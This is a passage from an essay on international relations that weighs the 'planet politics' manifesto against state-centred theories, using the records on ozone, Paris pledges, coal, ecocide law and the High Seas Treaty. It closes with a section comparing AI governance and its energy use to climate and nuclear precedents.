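Eckersley replies that nobody can test this theory, because its supporters can always reinterpret a surprising green policy as serving one of the five tasks. Ideas about what a state must do have also changed. Few governments in 1850 thought old-age pensions were their responsibility, but most governments that abolished them today would lose power. A government facing uninsurable damage and falling revenue might come to see a stable climate as its responsibility too.

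The history of the welfare state supports her view that states can change, but it doesn't show that they will do so in time. She expects states to anticipate threats to their own survival. Yet in an earlier article, she cites Peter Christoff's finding that very few states had even tried to include the cost of unavoidable climate damage in their budget forecasts.

In *The Green State in Transition*, Eckersley responds to Dan Bailey, who argues that a state cannot shrink its economy, stay solvent and spend more on the environment all at once. Eckersley denies that states must choose between growth and shrinkage. A government can help renewable energy expand while closing down fossil fuels and plastic packaging. The loss of tax revenue is a real but manageable problem. Britain raises more than £20 billion a year from fuel duty and will lose it as drivers switch to electric cars, but it can tax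 the miles they drive instead.

Eckersley says that green states will always be works in progress, or "works in regress", and cites Arthur Mol's finding that environmental ministries in rich countries have stagnated or declined since the 1990s. She does not predict success, and advises looking for the next politically possible step that makes larger changes easier. This advice is useful to officials, but it also makes her theory hard to test, because a state that gets greener counts as progress and one that does not counts as a setback.

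### A duty that states have accepted

Robert Falkner thinks that states have already taken on a shared ecological purpose. In *Environmentalism and Global International Society* (2021), he dates the change to the 1972 UN conference in Stockholm, where governments first declared that they all had a duty to protect the environment. Campaigners had sought such a commitment for half a century. By the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, the duty had universal recognition.

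Falkner belongs to the same school as Hedley Bull, and in effect adds environmental stewardship to Bull's list of institutions that hold the society of states together. He distinguishes these basic institutions from the treaties and organisations that states build on them. A treaty can fail while the duty behind it survives. In *The emergence of environmental stewardship as a primary institution*, Falkner and Buzan (2017) expected the duty of stewardship to last.

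Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro's speech to the UN General Assembly in 2019, after a season of fires in the Amazon, shows how such a duty can work. He rejected the idea that the forest belonged to humanity, but claimed to be committed to protecting it. A leader who felt no duty would not have needed to make that claim. Donald Trump is a harder case for Falkner. In 2025 he told the same assembly that climate change was a "con job", and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement again.

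Falkner acknowledges that the new duty has expanded only two of the five institutions that the manifesto attacks, diplomacy and international law. It has had little or no effect on war, the balance of power or the special role of the great powers. The Stockholm declaration also confirmed that states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources. Falkner accepts that the society of states may look like "the wrong place to look for a global environmental rescue", but he sees no available alternative to it.

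His history shows that a society of states can care about more than its members' survival and independence. It cannot establish that states care enough, because that depends on what their treaties have achieved.

### One planet, many societies

In *Nature and the international*, Olaf Corry defends the importance of the international for explaining the crisis. He argues that IR scholars have a weak grasp of nature, and that planetary thinkers have an equally weak grasp of the fact that people live in many separate societies. He builds on Justin Rosenberg, who wants IR scholars to study the consequences of this fact, as geographers study space and historians study time. Corry adds that every society lives by exchanging materials with nature, and that these exchanges affect other societies.

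His best example is the nineteenth-century trade in guano, or dried bird droppings:

1. European farmers sent food to growing cities, and the nutrients in it did not return to the soil. Yields fell.
2. Chemists found that guano restored them. The richest deposits lay on islands off Peru.
3. Merchants with the backing of European states shipped the guano away, and Chinese labourers dug it in conditions close to slavery.
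4. The deposits had taken thousands of years to form and soon ran out. Bird and fish populations collapsed, and Spain fought four South American countries for control of the trade.

European societies repaired the damage to their own soil by damaging nature somewhere else, at the expense of people who had no say in European politics. Describing this as humanity using up a resource would leave out most of what happened. Merchants also move fertiliser around within one country, but states sent navies to fight over it, which provinces of the same country do not usually do.

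The same reasoning helps to explain the spread of coal. Japan had little steam-powered industry in 1853, when American warships, two of them steamers, arrived to demand that it open its ports. Within a few decades its government was promoting mines, railways and steelworks, largely so that foreign powers could not dominate it. A single world society might also have burned coal, but it would not have had this reason to industrialise so quickly.

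Corry directs the argument at the manifesto, which he thinks treats the international as an illusion and replaces it with a single "we". He makes a similar complaint about Chandler and colleagues, who attack the manifesto's politics but also lose interest in relations between societies. Corry exaggerates the manifesto's position, since Burke and colleagues concede that IR can still explain power politics. But they blame both capitalism and state bargaining without saying how the two are connected. Corry connects them by arguing that rival societies adopted fossil-fuelled industry partly to keep up with one another.

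None of this means that states protect nature well. A society need not be a state, and many societies could live under a planetary council, but Corry argues that they would still differ. If engineers learned to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, he expects struggles over "the global thermostat". Russia might prefer a higher setting than India, and giving the biosphere a seat on the council would not remove the disagreement.

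### Newton's laws and the limits of IR

Hannes Peltonen, who teaches international politics in Finland, compared ordinary IR with Newtonian physics in a 2017 post on Duck of Minerva. Newton's laws fail for very small and very large things, but engineers still use them to build bridges. According to Peltonen, IR that starts from anarchy between states likewise still works on its usual subjects, but works less well on very small things such as germs and very large ones such as the climate.

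Disease has certainly upset the plans of states. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to reconquer what is now Haiti. Yellow fever killed much of the army, and the next year France sold its Louisiana territory to the United States. A scholar who compared only the two sides' armies would probably have expected France to win.

Ordinary IR is better at explaining outcomes that depend on how states bargain than outcomes that depend on how the Earth responds, whatever the size of the subject. On climate change, for example, realists explain well why governments wait for each other to cut emissions first, but they do worse at explaining what the emissions then do to fisheries, coastlines and borders.

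The comparison also makes planet politics look stronger than it is. Physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, which gives almost the same results in everyday cases and better ones elsewhere, such as in predicting the orbit of Mercury. Planet politics has no theory that reproduces the successes of ordinary IR and improves on them. Peltonen, who likes the project, calls it promising but unrefined. He would extend it beyond living things to air, water and rock, and he doubts that it can stop putting humans first, because humans would still interpret whatever other species "say".

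In *Rethinking International Relations in the Age of the Anthropocene*, an essay for E-International Relations, Valentina Orbacchi (2026) denies that the discipline needs a revolution. Constructivists, feminists and postcolonial scholars had already questioned the focus on states, and some of them the focus on humans. Writers on the Anthropocene apply similar methods to a new subject, the planet. Orbacchi worries that scholars who reject the older approaches entirely will lose tools they still need.

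This argument defends the discipline well but state-centred theory poorly, since most of the traditions Orbacchi wants to extend criticise that theory. Orbacchi also disagrees with the manifesto less than the manifesto's subtitle suggests, since Orbacchi accepts its firmest demand, a change of subject matter.

### What planet politics has to refute

Planet politics is compatible with the view that states best explain much of what happens, and its proposal for a coal treaty to stop free riders relies on that view. It requires only that such explanations be incomplete, and Corry and Peltonen agree that they are.

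Planet politics has to reject the idea that loyalty to one's own state always comes first. If Norwegians owed Norway their first loyalty in every conflict, no argument about melting ice could justify leaving profitable gas in the ground. But planet politics can allow a weaker loyalty, like that of parents, who may spend more on their own children than on the neighbours' but have no right to poison the neighbours' well. None of the writers here defends the stronger version, so this is the easiest of the three claims to answer.

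The hardest argument for planet politics to answer is that states are the best available means of action. Burke and Fishel want a council whose decisions would bind governments. To justify it, they have to show that people would achieve more by building the council than by spending the same effort on elections, national laws and ordinary treaties. Showing that states have failed is not enough, because the alternatives may be worse. The European court's ruling against logging in Białowieża Forest is useful evidence for Burke and Fishel, since the court overruled a government and the logging stopped. But it is also evidence for Falkner and Eckersley, because states created the court and gave it the power to threaten fines.

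### Rivalry and fossil fuels

Gerard Toal, a geographer at Virginia Tech, agrees that states are central to the explanation and finds this alarming. In *Oceans Rise Empires Fall*, Toal (2024) argues that competition between great powers drives climate breakdown and prevents governments from stopping it. A government that fears its rivals wants a growing economy and strong armed forces, and both need a great deal of energy. Toal therefore expects governments to put access to fossil fuels first, even if they would like to cut emissions in principle. According to Library Journal's review, the book traces this thinking back to British and German imperialists of the late nineteenth century.

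The war in Ukraine, one of Toal's main cases, supports only part of the argument. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany restarted coal power stations and European governments competed for shipments of liquefied gas. But they also built wind and solar power faster, and emissions from the European Union's power stations fell sharply the following year. France had responded similarly to the 1973 oil crisis, reducing its dependence on foreign fuel by building enough nuclear reactors to supply about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990.

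Rivalry seems to push governments towards whatever energy they think is secure. Countries that import their fuel may well turn to wind, sunlight or uranium, while China and India, which have large coal reserves, often turn to coal. Toal's claim is strongest for countries like these, which burn most of the world's coal.

Toal and Lieven reach different conclusions, but both think that great powers waste their strength on contests over territory. Lieven also wants to rouse national feeling, though governments have usually found it easier to turn that feeling against foreigners than to use it to cut carbon emissions.

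Toal's argument helps planet politics explain why states fail to protect the planet, but it also makes the proposed remedy harder to achieve. Governments that refuse to give up coal because they fear a rival are unlikely to let a council force them to. States may be unable to create institutions that protect the planet until rivalry eases, and those institutions may not survive if it returns. For example, states set up the Arctic Council five years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and seven of its eight members stopped attending its meetings a week after Russia invaded Ukraine.

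## What the record of states on planetary problems shows

Governments signed treaties on planetary problems long before the manifesto and have signed more since, so part of this dispute can be checked against results. Burke and colleagues expected states to manage narrow problems and fail on broad ones, because sovereign governments bargain over their interests and any of them can refuse. Lieven, Falkner and Eckersley expect more of states, though none promises success. Lieven relies on national interest, Falkner on an accepted duty, and Eckersley on pressure from citizens. Both sides can explain an easy success, so the hard cases matter most.

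### The ozone layer

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A follower of Keohane would have expected the agreement to work if governments could check on each other. A strict realist would have been less sure, because the treaty required some countries to give up an export industry. In their manifesto, Burke and colleagues allowed for success because they thought ozone depletion had causes that "can be localized" and that ordinary international regimes could manage.

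The Montreal Protocol has worked. Every state has ratified it, and governments have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it bans, according to Meteorological Technology International's *ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*. Since 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third relative to its level before the ozone hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the 2022 assessment's projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its maximum ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO 2026). A single year's hole is weak evidence of recovery, because the weather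 over Antarctica also affects its size.

The first cuts were modest, and governments tightened them as the science and the substitutes improved. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, so companies could not escape the rules by moving production abroad and selling back to members. Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. In the roundtable by Sluga and colleagues, Dalby credits the arrangement's flexibility, which encouraged research and innovation, but calls ozone a "narrow" success.

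The Montreal Protocol has survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers without the involvement of any international police force, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

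That kind of detection may become harder. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are delaying the recovery. States can close this gap by amending the treaty, as they did in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons. According to Carbon News, that amendment has 164 parties and should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

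So sovereignty does not always prevent states from protecting the planet. This counts against the manifesto's broadest claims, such as that the state system is failing "the reality of the planet", but not against its narrower claim that climate change is a different kind of problem from ozone depletion.

### The warming forecast of 2016

The Paris Agreement is the harder case, because each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Burke and colleagues complained that the agreement contained "no firm and enforceable plans", and wrote that emissions trends were leading to average warming of 3.7–5.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Their introduction gives a slightly different range of three to five degrees, and a note quotes the Global Carbon Project's range of 3.2–5.4°C by 2100. Lieven would have expected governments to cut emissions where they saw a national advantage,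 and to miss the common goal if their combined cuts were too small.

Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares policies and pledges with the Paris goals. The 2026 estimates below come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Those for 2024 and 2025 come from the abstract of *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the estimate for the time of the Paris conference comes from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

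| Estimate | Warming this century on current trends or policies | Warming if governments keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| The manifesto, 2016 | 3.7–5.5°C | More than 2°C |
| UNEP, for the time of the Paris conference | About 4°C | – |
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The current projection is almost a degree below the bottom of the manifesto's range. Small year-to-year changes mean less, because UNEP also revises its methods, which produced 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. Part of the large drop since 2016 comes from correcting a forecast that was too high, rather than from diplomacy. The Global Carbon Project's range came from some of the most carbon-intensive scenarios then in use, which assumed growth in coal burning that many researchers now consider implausible.

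States contributed a good deal to the rest, though not always through the treaty. Germany paid generous prices for solar power from 2000, which created a market, and China supported the factories that made panels cheap. Neither government acted only for the climate. According to UNEP's summary, republished in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), wind and solar power have grown faster since Paris than even the most optimistic forecasts, and there is evidence that climate policies are reducing emissions. Global greenhouse gas emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade, about half the earlier rate.

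Global greenhouse gas emissions still grew over the decade. They reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, level with the record set the year before. Over the decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. UNEP now says that warming above 1.5°C is "imminent and unavoidable".

Governments have also pledged much smaller emissions cuts than are needed. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and return it to 1.5°C by 2100. The pledges would cut them by 11–15 per cent if governments kept all of them.

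Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels may fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to wind and solar power and partly to the conflict in Iran, which reduced oil use. The reduction caused by the conflict did not come from climate policy, and emissions could rise again when oil use recovers. Carbon dioxide emissions from all sources, including cleared forests and burning peat, are still expected to rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

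Burke and colleagues were too pessimistic about how much the planet would warm, but right that voluntary pledges would not keep warming below 2°C. Their warning was reasonable given the trends at the time, though they underestimated how far governments and companies could change those trends without a new world order.

Whether 2.8°C of warming counts as progress depends partly on whose security is considered. A finance minister would see large savings compared with 4°C, but the difference hardly matters for coral reefs, since Dawn reports that 2°C would already destroy 99 per cent of them.

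### Coal without a ban

The manifesto's proposed treaty was based on the assumption that fear of free riders is the main obstacle to giving up coal. If that is true, coal use should have stayed high without a ban. State-centred writers would expect a more uneven result, with countries giving up coal once they had a secure and affordable alternative.

States have a mixed record on coal. World coal use rose from roughly 7.5 billion tonnes in 2016 to a record of about 8.8 billion in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, and the Global Carbon Project expects emissions from coal to rise by 0.6 per cent in 2026. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, stress that fossil emissions as a whole have not yet peaked. But Britain gave up coal power without a treaty to protect it from free riders, and South Korea, which has one of the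 world's larger fleets of coal power stations, joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance in 2025.

China is the most important case and the hardest to classify. It burns more than half of the world's coal, and its coal use rose slightly in 2026. But the Global Carbon Project estimates that China also accounts for half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles. Its government promotes both coal and its replacements, which makes sense if it cares most about secure energy, as Toal's argument would suggest. India's emissions are growing faster, by a projected 4.4 per cent in 2026.

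Diplomats have come closer to addressing coal but have not agreed to ban it. At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, the draft text called for a "phase-out" of coal power, and India, with Chinese support, had this changed to a "phase-down" in the final hours. The manifesto had blamed this kind of weakening on the consensus rule. Two years later in Dubai, governments agreed to "transition away" from fossil fuels but set no dates for particular countries.

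To avoid the consensus rule, campaigners have proposed a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would cover oil and gas as well as coal. The wider coverage addresses the complaint that a ban on coal alone would be harder on India than on Norway. By the end of 2025, 18 countries had called for negotiations. Most are small island states, though they include Colombia, a large coal exporter. China, India and the United States had not joined the call. In April 2026, Colombia and the Netherlands hosted a first conference on moving away from fossil fuels in the Colombian coal port of Santa Marta. Dozens of governments took part, but they met for discussion and did not negotiate a treaty.

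Nobody has tried the coal ban, so it would be unfair to call it a failure. The campaign for it shows how hard the first step is. A treaty among countries that burn little coal may help them speak jointly, but it can't guarantee a steelmaker in Germany or India that competitors will pay the same costs.

### Ecocide and the duty to protect the climate

The campaign to outlaw ecocide, which Burke and Fishel support, reached the International Criminal Court in September 2024, when Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding it to the crimes that the court can try. Planet politics suggests that states that profit from the damage would resist, and Falkner would expect the norm to spread slowly. Events so far fit Falkner's expectation better, since the court's members have not adopted the amendment. Even if two-thirds of them did, those that rejected it could exempt their own citizens and territory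 from it. China, India, Russia and the United States do not belong to the court.

The European Union moved faster, adopting a directive on environmental crime in 2024. It requires member states to punish the most serious offences more heavily, including the widespread destruction of an ecosystem, and its preamble says that these can include conduct "comparable to ecocide". The maximum prison sentence for these offences must be at least eight years, and the maximum fine for companies must be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. A permit is no defence if the company got it by corruption or if the permit plainly breaks the law. Member states had until May 2026 to change their national codes, so there is little evidence yet on whether prosecutors will use these powers.

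The directive is a partial success for both sides. States wrote it and their police will enforce it, as Eckersley would expect. But they wrote it through a union whose law can bind a government that voted against it, which makes it closer than an ordinary treaty to what Burke and Fishel want.

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states must use their best efforts to prevent serious harm to the climate. The court had an easier task than legislators, because it only had to state what the law already required. It held that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, applies alongside the climate treaties, rejecting the argument of several large emitters that the treaties contained all their obligations. It also said that a government's climate target must be able to contribute to the 1.5°C goal. A state may break international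 law if it fails to act on fossil fuels, including by granting exploration licences or subsidies, and a state harmed as a result may be able to claim compensation.

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change went further than a cynic about state-centred law would have expected. The UN General Assembly, whose members are all states, requested the opinion without a vote. The judges also answered the common excuse that one country's share of emissions is too small to matter, saying that each state is responsible for its own conduct.

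But planet politics called for more than duties between states. The court treated protecting the climate as a duty states owe to one another and to people, and gave ecosystems no standing. Three weeks earlier, a narrow majority of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further by endorsing the idea that nature has rights. Neither opinion has had a measurable effect on emissions. Their influence will depend on national judges, some of whom can order a ministry to withdraw a licence.

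### A treaty for the open ocean

The high seas, the waters beyond any country's zone of control, cover nearly two-thirds of the ocean. If territorial sovereignty is the main obstacle to cooperation, states might cooperate more easily there than on land, since no state owns these waters. Cooperation would be harder there than on land if the main obstacle is free riding, because any fleet can take fish that another has spared.

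Governments discussed protecting the high seas for almost two decades before they adopted the High Seas Treaty in June 2023. It received its sixtieth ratification in September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026. Members can now create protected areas in international waters and must assess the environmental effects of new activities there. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

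Under the treaty, members must first seek consensus on a protected area, but if they fail, three-quarters of those voting can create it. The manifesto demanded this kind of change when it said that "voting rules and attitudes must change". An outvoted member can still avoid being bound by objecting on limited grounds. The treaty also leaves most fishing to existing regional bodies, so a protected area will do little for tuna unless those bodies cooperate. Members have not yet created a protected area under the treaty.

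### American withdrawals

A realist would expect other states to relax their efforts when the largest economy leaves an agreement, while Falkner would expect the shared duty to outlast the departure. Supporters of planet politics would argue that agreements governments can leave are a weak way to protect the planet.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. The same month, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the 1992 UN climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement is based. According to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in a report that leaving Paris and reversing American climate policies would add about 0.1°C to global warming. The US government asked UNEP to remove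 US data from the report, but UNEP's director refused on the grounds that there is only one atmosphere.

No other member had left the agreement when the US withdrawal took effect. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies had fallen from 3.1 to 2.8°C in the year the United States was preparing to leave. This counts against a simple realist prediction that the agreement would collapse. It supports Falkner less strongly, because governments may have stayed to benefit their clean industries, or because an agreement without penalties demands little of its members. The new pledges themselves "barely moved the needle", according to the 2025 abstract.

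Coal use in the United States jumped in 2025, but the country's emissions will probably fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026, even though it is outside the climate agreement. Gas prices and the weather explain much of both changes. Membership of a climate treaty is evidently a poor guide to a country's emissions in a given year.

The United States has behaved differently over refrigerants. In 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons by 69 votes to 27, with support from both parties. American chemical companies had developed the replacements and wanted to sell them.

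### Substitutes, producers or sovereignty

That vote suggests one explanation for the whole record, which is that governments protect the planet when doing so is cheap. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared earlier estimates of two treaties' costs and benefits for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits worth over $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Cutting CFCs would have paid off even if the United States had acted alone. For the Kyoto Protocol, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the cost at about $325 billion and the benefits at about $12 billion. The Reagan administration backed the Montreal Protocol, and the Senate never voted on Kyoto. The Clinton administration's own estimate of Kyoto's cost was far lower, and later research puts climate damage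 much higher, so the real contrast was probably less extreme.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Coal | Life on the high seas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Close to market by 1987 | Costly in 2016; now often cheaper for new power stations, but with extra costs for grids and storage | None for a fleet that depends on the closed area |
| Producers | A few dozen chemical companies | Thousands of mines, though China burns over half the coal | Fleets from about half a dozen places take most of the catch |
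| Can a state refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits if it joins |
| Result | Nearly complete phase-out | Record use in 2025 | Treaty in force, no protected areas yet |

The cost of substitutes is the explanation that fits these cases best, but policy partly determines that cost. DuPont, then the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its search for replacements in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked probable. Solar panels became cheap after governments had paid for them at higher prices. A government that waits for a cheap substitute before acting may therefore wait longer than it needs to.

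Coal is harder to deal with than the chemicals were because so much depends on it, from miners' wages to the electricity supply of whole provinces. The number of producers explains less than it seems to. A few dozen chemical companies were easier to deal with than every mine and power station on Earth, but China and India together burn about 70 per cent of the world's coal, so their two governments could do more than the other 190 or so combined.

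States were sovereign in every case, so sovereignty alone cannot explain why cooperation succeeded on ozone but not on coal. A reasonable defence of planet politics is that the right to refuse may do no harm when a solution pays for itself but may prevent cooperation when it is expensive. On this view, the manifesto should have said that sovereignty makes cooperation harder, instead of suggesting that it rules cooperation out.

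One of two ways to test that claim with existing governments is to look within countries, where a national government doesn't have to negotiate with an equal. The US federal government has authority over Wyoming's coal mines, and the Indian government over much of India's coal industry, yet neither has closed them down. Miners, companies and consumers evidently resist closures even when no international border is involved.

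States in the European Union have given up some of their right to refuse collective decisions. They share a limit on emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and by 2024 those emissions were about half their 2005 level. Burke and Fishel can fairly cite this as evidence for binding authority above the state. But the members are mostly rich and joined by choice, and Britain closed its last coal power station after leaving the EU. Such authority seems to help, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

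### Results that would count against each side

No planetary authority has ever existed, so nobody can compare states with one. A council with power over emissions might have kept warming below 2°C, but governments might also have ignored it, or it might have started a war. The lack of an alternative also does not prove that states are doing as well as any institution could.

The record is also biased because governments choose which treaties to sign, and they prefer those that require little more than they would have done anyway. States therefore look more effective when judged by their successful treaties than by planetary problems as a whole, because many of the worst problems have no strong treaty. Both sides can also explain away evidence against them, since supporters of planet politics can call any success narrow, as Dalby does with ozone, and Eckersley can call any failure a work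 in progress.

Dates and numbers would make both positions easier to test. If states cut global emissions by about 45 per cent by 2035, using national laws and ordinary treaties, it would be hard to argue that a world of sovereign states cannot deal with climate change. A fall of the size already pledged would not be enough to undermine that claim, and neither would a fall caused by war or recession.

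The state-centred writers' argument would be much weaker if clean power, including storage, became cheaper than coal almost everywhere and the main powers still kept burning coal because they feared each other. The obstacle would then be rivalry between states rather than the price of the alternative. Their argument would be weaker still if international bodies that can outvote a state did clearly better than those that cannot on problems of similar difficulty.

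The oceans may soon allow a comparison between consensus and majority voting. A commission of 26 states and the European Union manages marine life around Antarctica by consensus. In 2016 it agreed to protect a large part of the Ross Sea, but Russia and China have repeatedly blocked further reserves since then. Under the High Seas Treaty, three-quarters of the members can vote to create a reserve elsewhere. There will be evidence for the manifesto's demand for different voting rules if members create several reserves this way and the fleets of outvoted countries stay away. If outvoted members opt out and fishing continues, the rules will have made little difference.

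## Artificial intelligence and other technological dangers

If rivalry makes states bad at protecting the climate and the oceans, it may also make them bad at controlling dangerous technologies. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that used to need human thought, is a good test of this because companies and governments compete to develop it, and some of its inventors warn that it could lead to human extinction. But Burke and colleagues designed planet politics to deal with ecological damage, so their arguments don't automatically apply to AI.

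### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

The dangerous technology in Burke and colleagues' 2016 manifesto is the nuclear bomb. They never mention AI, although the industry was taking shape as they wrote. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, announced its founding on 11 December 2015, one day before governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the physicist Niels Bohr and others who had worked on the bomb thought it had overturned the basic principles of war. The strategist Bernard Brodie hoped in 1946 that nuclear war would be delayed long enough for society to "adjust its politics to its physics". People briefly discussed world government and a ban on the weapons. But talks in the UN Atomic Energy Commission failed in 1948, and the weapons became another subject for bargaining between rival states. The manifesto's question, "Can we match the planet with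 our politics?", echoes Brodie.

The nuclear precedent is less damning than the manifesto suggests. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to guess whether a warning of incoming American missiles was false, and he guessed correctly. Nobody knows how much of this record was luck and how much shows that states can contain a dangerous technology without a higher authority.

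Burke and colleagues argue that the ecological crisis is a different kind of danger. They expect extinctions caused by ordinary consumption and industry to be slower but "more probable" than a nuclear winter, the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities could bring. They don't estimate either probability. They are plainly right in the sense that species are already disappearing, but a government also has to consider how bad each outcome would be. Crop models published in 2022 suggested that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Even a 1 per cent chance of that is as bad, on average, as the certain death of 50 million.

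They also think that "nuclear winter" and "omnicide", the killing of everyone, are inadequate terms for mass extinction. They call these terms "asymptotic" because the destruction described comes close to total without reaching it, since a frozen planet would still have some life. But some life would also survive a mass extinction as they define it.

A better reason for separate terms is that the victims may differ. A disease made in a laboratory could kill every human and leave forests growing over the cities. Someone who cares only about human survival could imagine nothing worse, while someone who cares only about ecosystems might consider it an improvement. Burke and colleagues would reject the second view because they want humans and other species to survive together, but their manifesto offers little guidance on a danger that threatens humans alone.

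### Brief mentions since the manifesto

In his part of the roundtable by Sluga and colleagues, Dalby mentions AI once, listing it with climate change, biodiversity, financial instability and inequality as a problem that global institutions have failed to deal with. He discusses the film *Oppenheimer* at more length, using it to ask how anyone could control nuclear weapons once they were "loose in the world", and what responsibility their makers had after politicians took charge of them. AI researchers now face similar questions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has since warned about the technology.

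Fishel's contribution to the roundtable suggests why the comparison goes no further. She wants IR to adopt "a relational ethos rather than a survivalist one", which means learning to live well with other beings instead of concentrating on staying alive. She asks whether people will be able to breathe and eat, and how much other life will remain. These questions are sensible for climate change but less useful for deciding whether a company should release a system that could help a terrorist design a virus, because the main question there is survival.

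In their reply to the reviewers, Blake and Gilman write, "You cannot deter a virus or compel a carbon compound." This is a good argument against relying on armies to deal with pandemics and warming. But a government can deter or compel an AI company, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. Blake and Gilman admit they could have written more about how digital platforms fit into their plan. They also expect automated systems of control to become more common in planetary governance, so they see computing more as a tool than a danger.

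### Warming and AI as the same kind of problem

The political scientist Peter Katzenstein discusses this much more fully in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He uses "intravention" to mean changing something from the inside. Unlike an engineer repairing a bridge, people who burn coal live in the climate they alter. Similarly, people who talk to chatbots every day may start to write like them, and companies then train new chatbots on what those people write.

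Katzenstein also separates "small" worlds, in which people can calculate the odds, from "large" ones, in which they cannot even list what might happen. An insurer can use a century of records to estimate how often a house will flood, but nobody has records of what happens after people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Climate change is partly a large world too. Scientists can estimate the most likely warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but the economist Martin Weitzman, whom Katzenstein quotes, worried about the unlikely extremes: "It's not the median values that are gonna kill us."

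Katzenstein therefore distrusts precise forecasts about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, put the chance that AI would match general human abilities by 2027 at 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophic harm at around 70 per cent. Katzenstein objects that such figures present ignorance as probability. He has a point, since nobody can check a 70 per cent forecast against earlier cases. But a government still has to decide how many inspectors to send to AI laboratories and how many to chemical plants, and it can't do so by saying that everything is uncertain. Rough numbers at least let other people see the judgement behind the decision and challenge it.

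Some of the chapter was out of date when it appeared in November 2025. Katzenstein writes that AI "helps with narrow tasks", and he credits Google with the image generator DALL-E 2, which OpenAI made. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The idea of intravention doesn't depend on these details, but they make powerful AI seem further away than it is.

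Electricity is the clearest physical link between the two subjects. Katzenstein cites an International Energy Agency estimate that running all of the world's 9 billion daily web searches through ChatGPT would take another 10 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as 1.5 million people in the European Union use. That is roughly 3 watt-hours a search. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, less than a tenth as much. But total use has kept rising as companies build more data centres. The agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to double by 2030.

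Katzenstein weighs this against possible savings, such as more efficient flight paths and homes that might emit up to 40 per cent less carbon dioxide, and concludes that nobody can know the net effect. Either way, AI's energy use needs no new theory, because a gas-powered data centre warms the planet in the same way as a steelworks and a limit on emissions would cover both.

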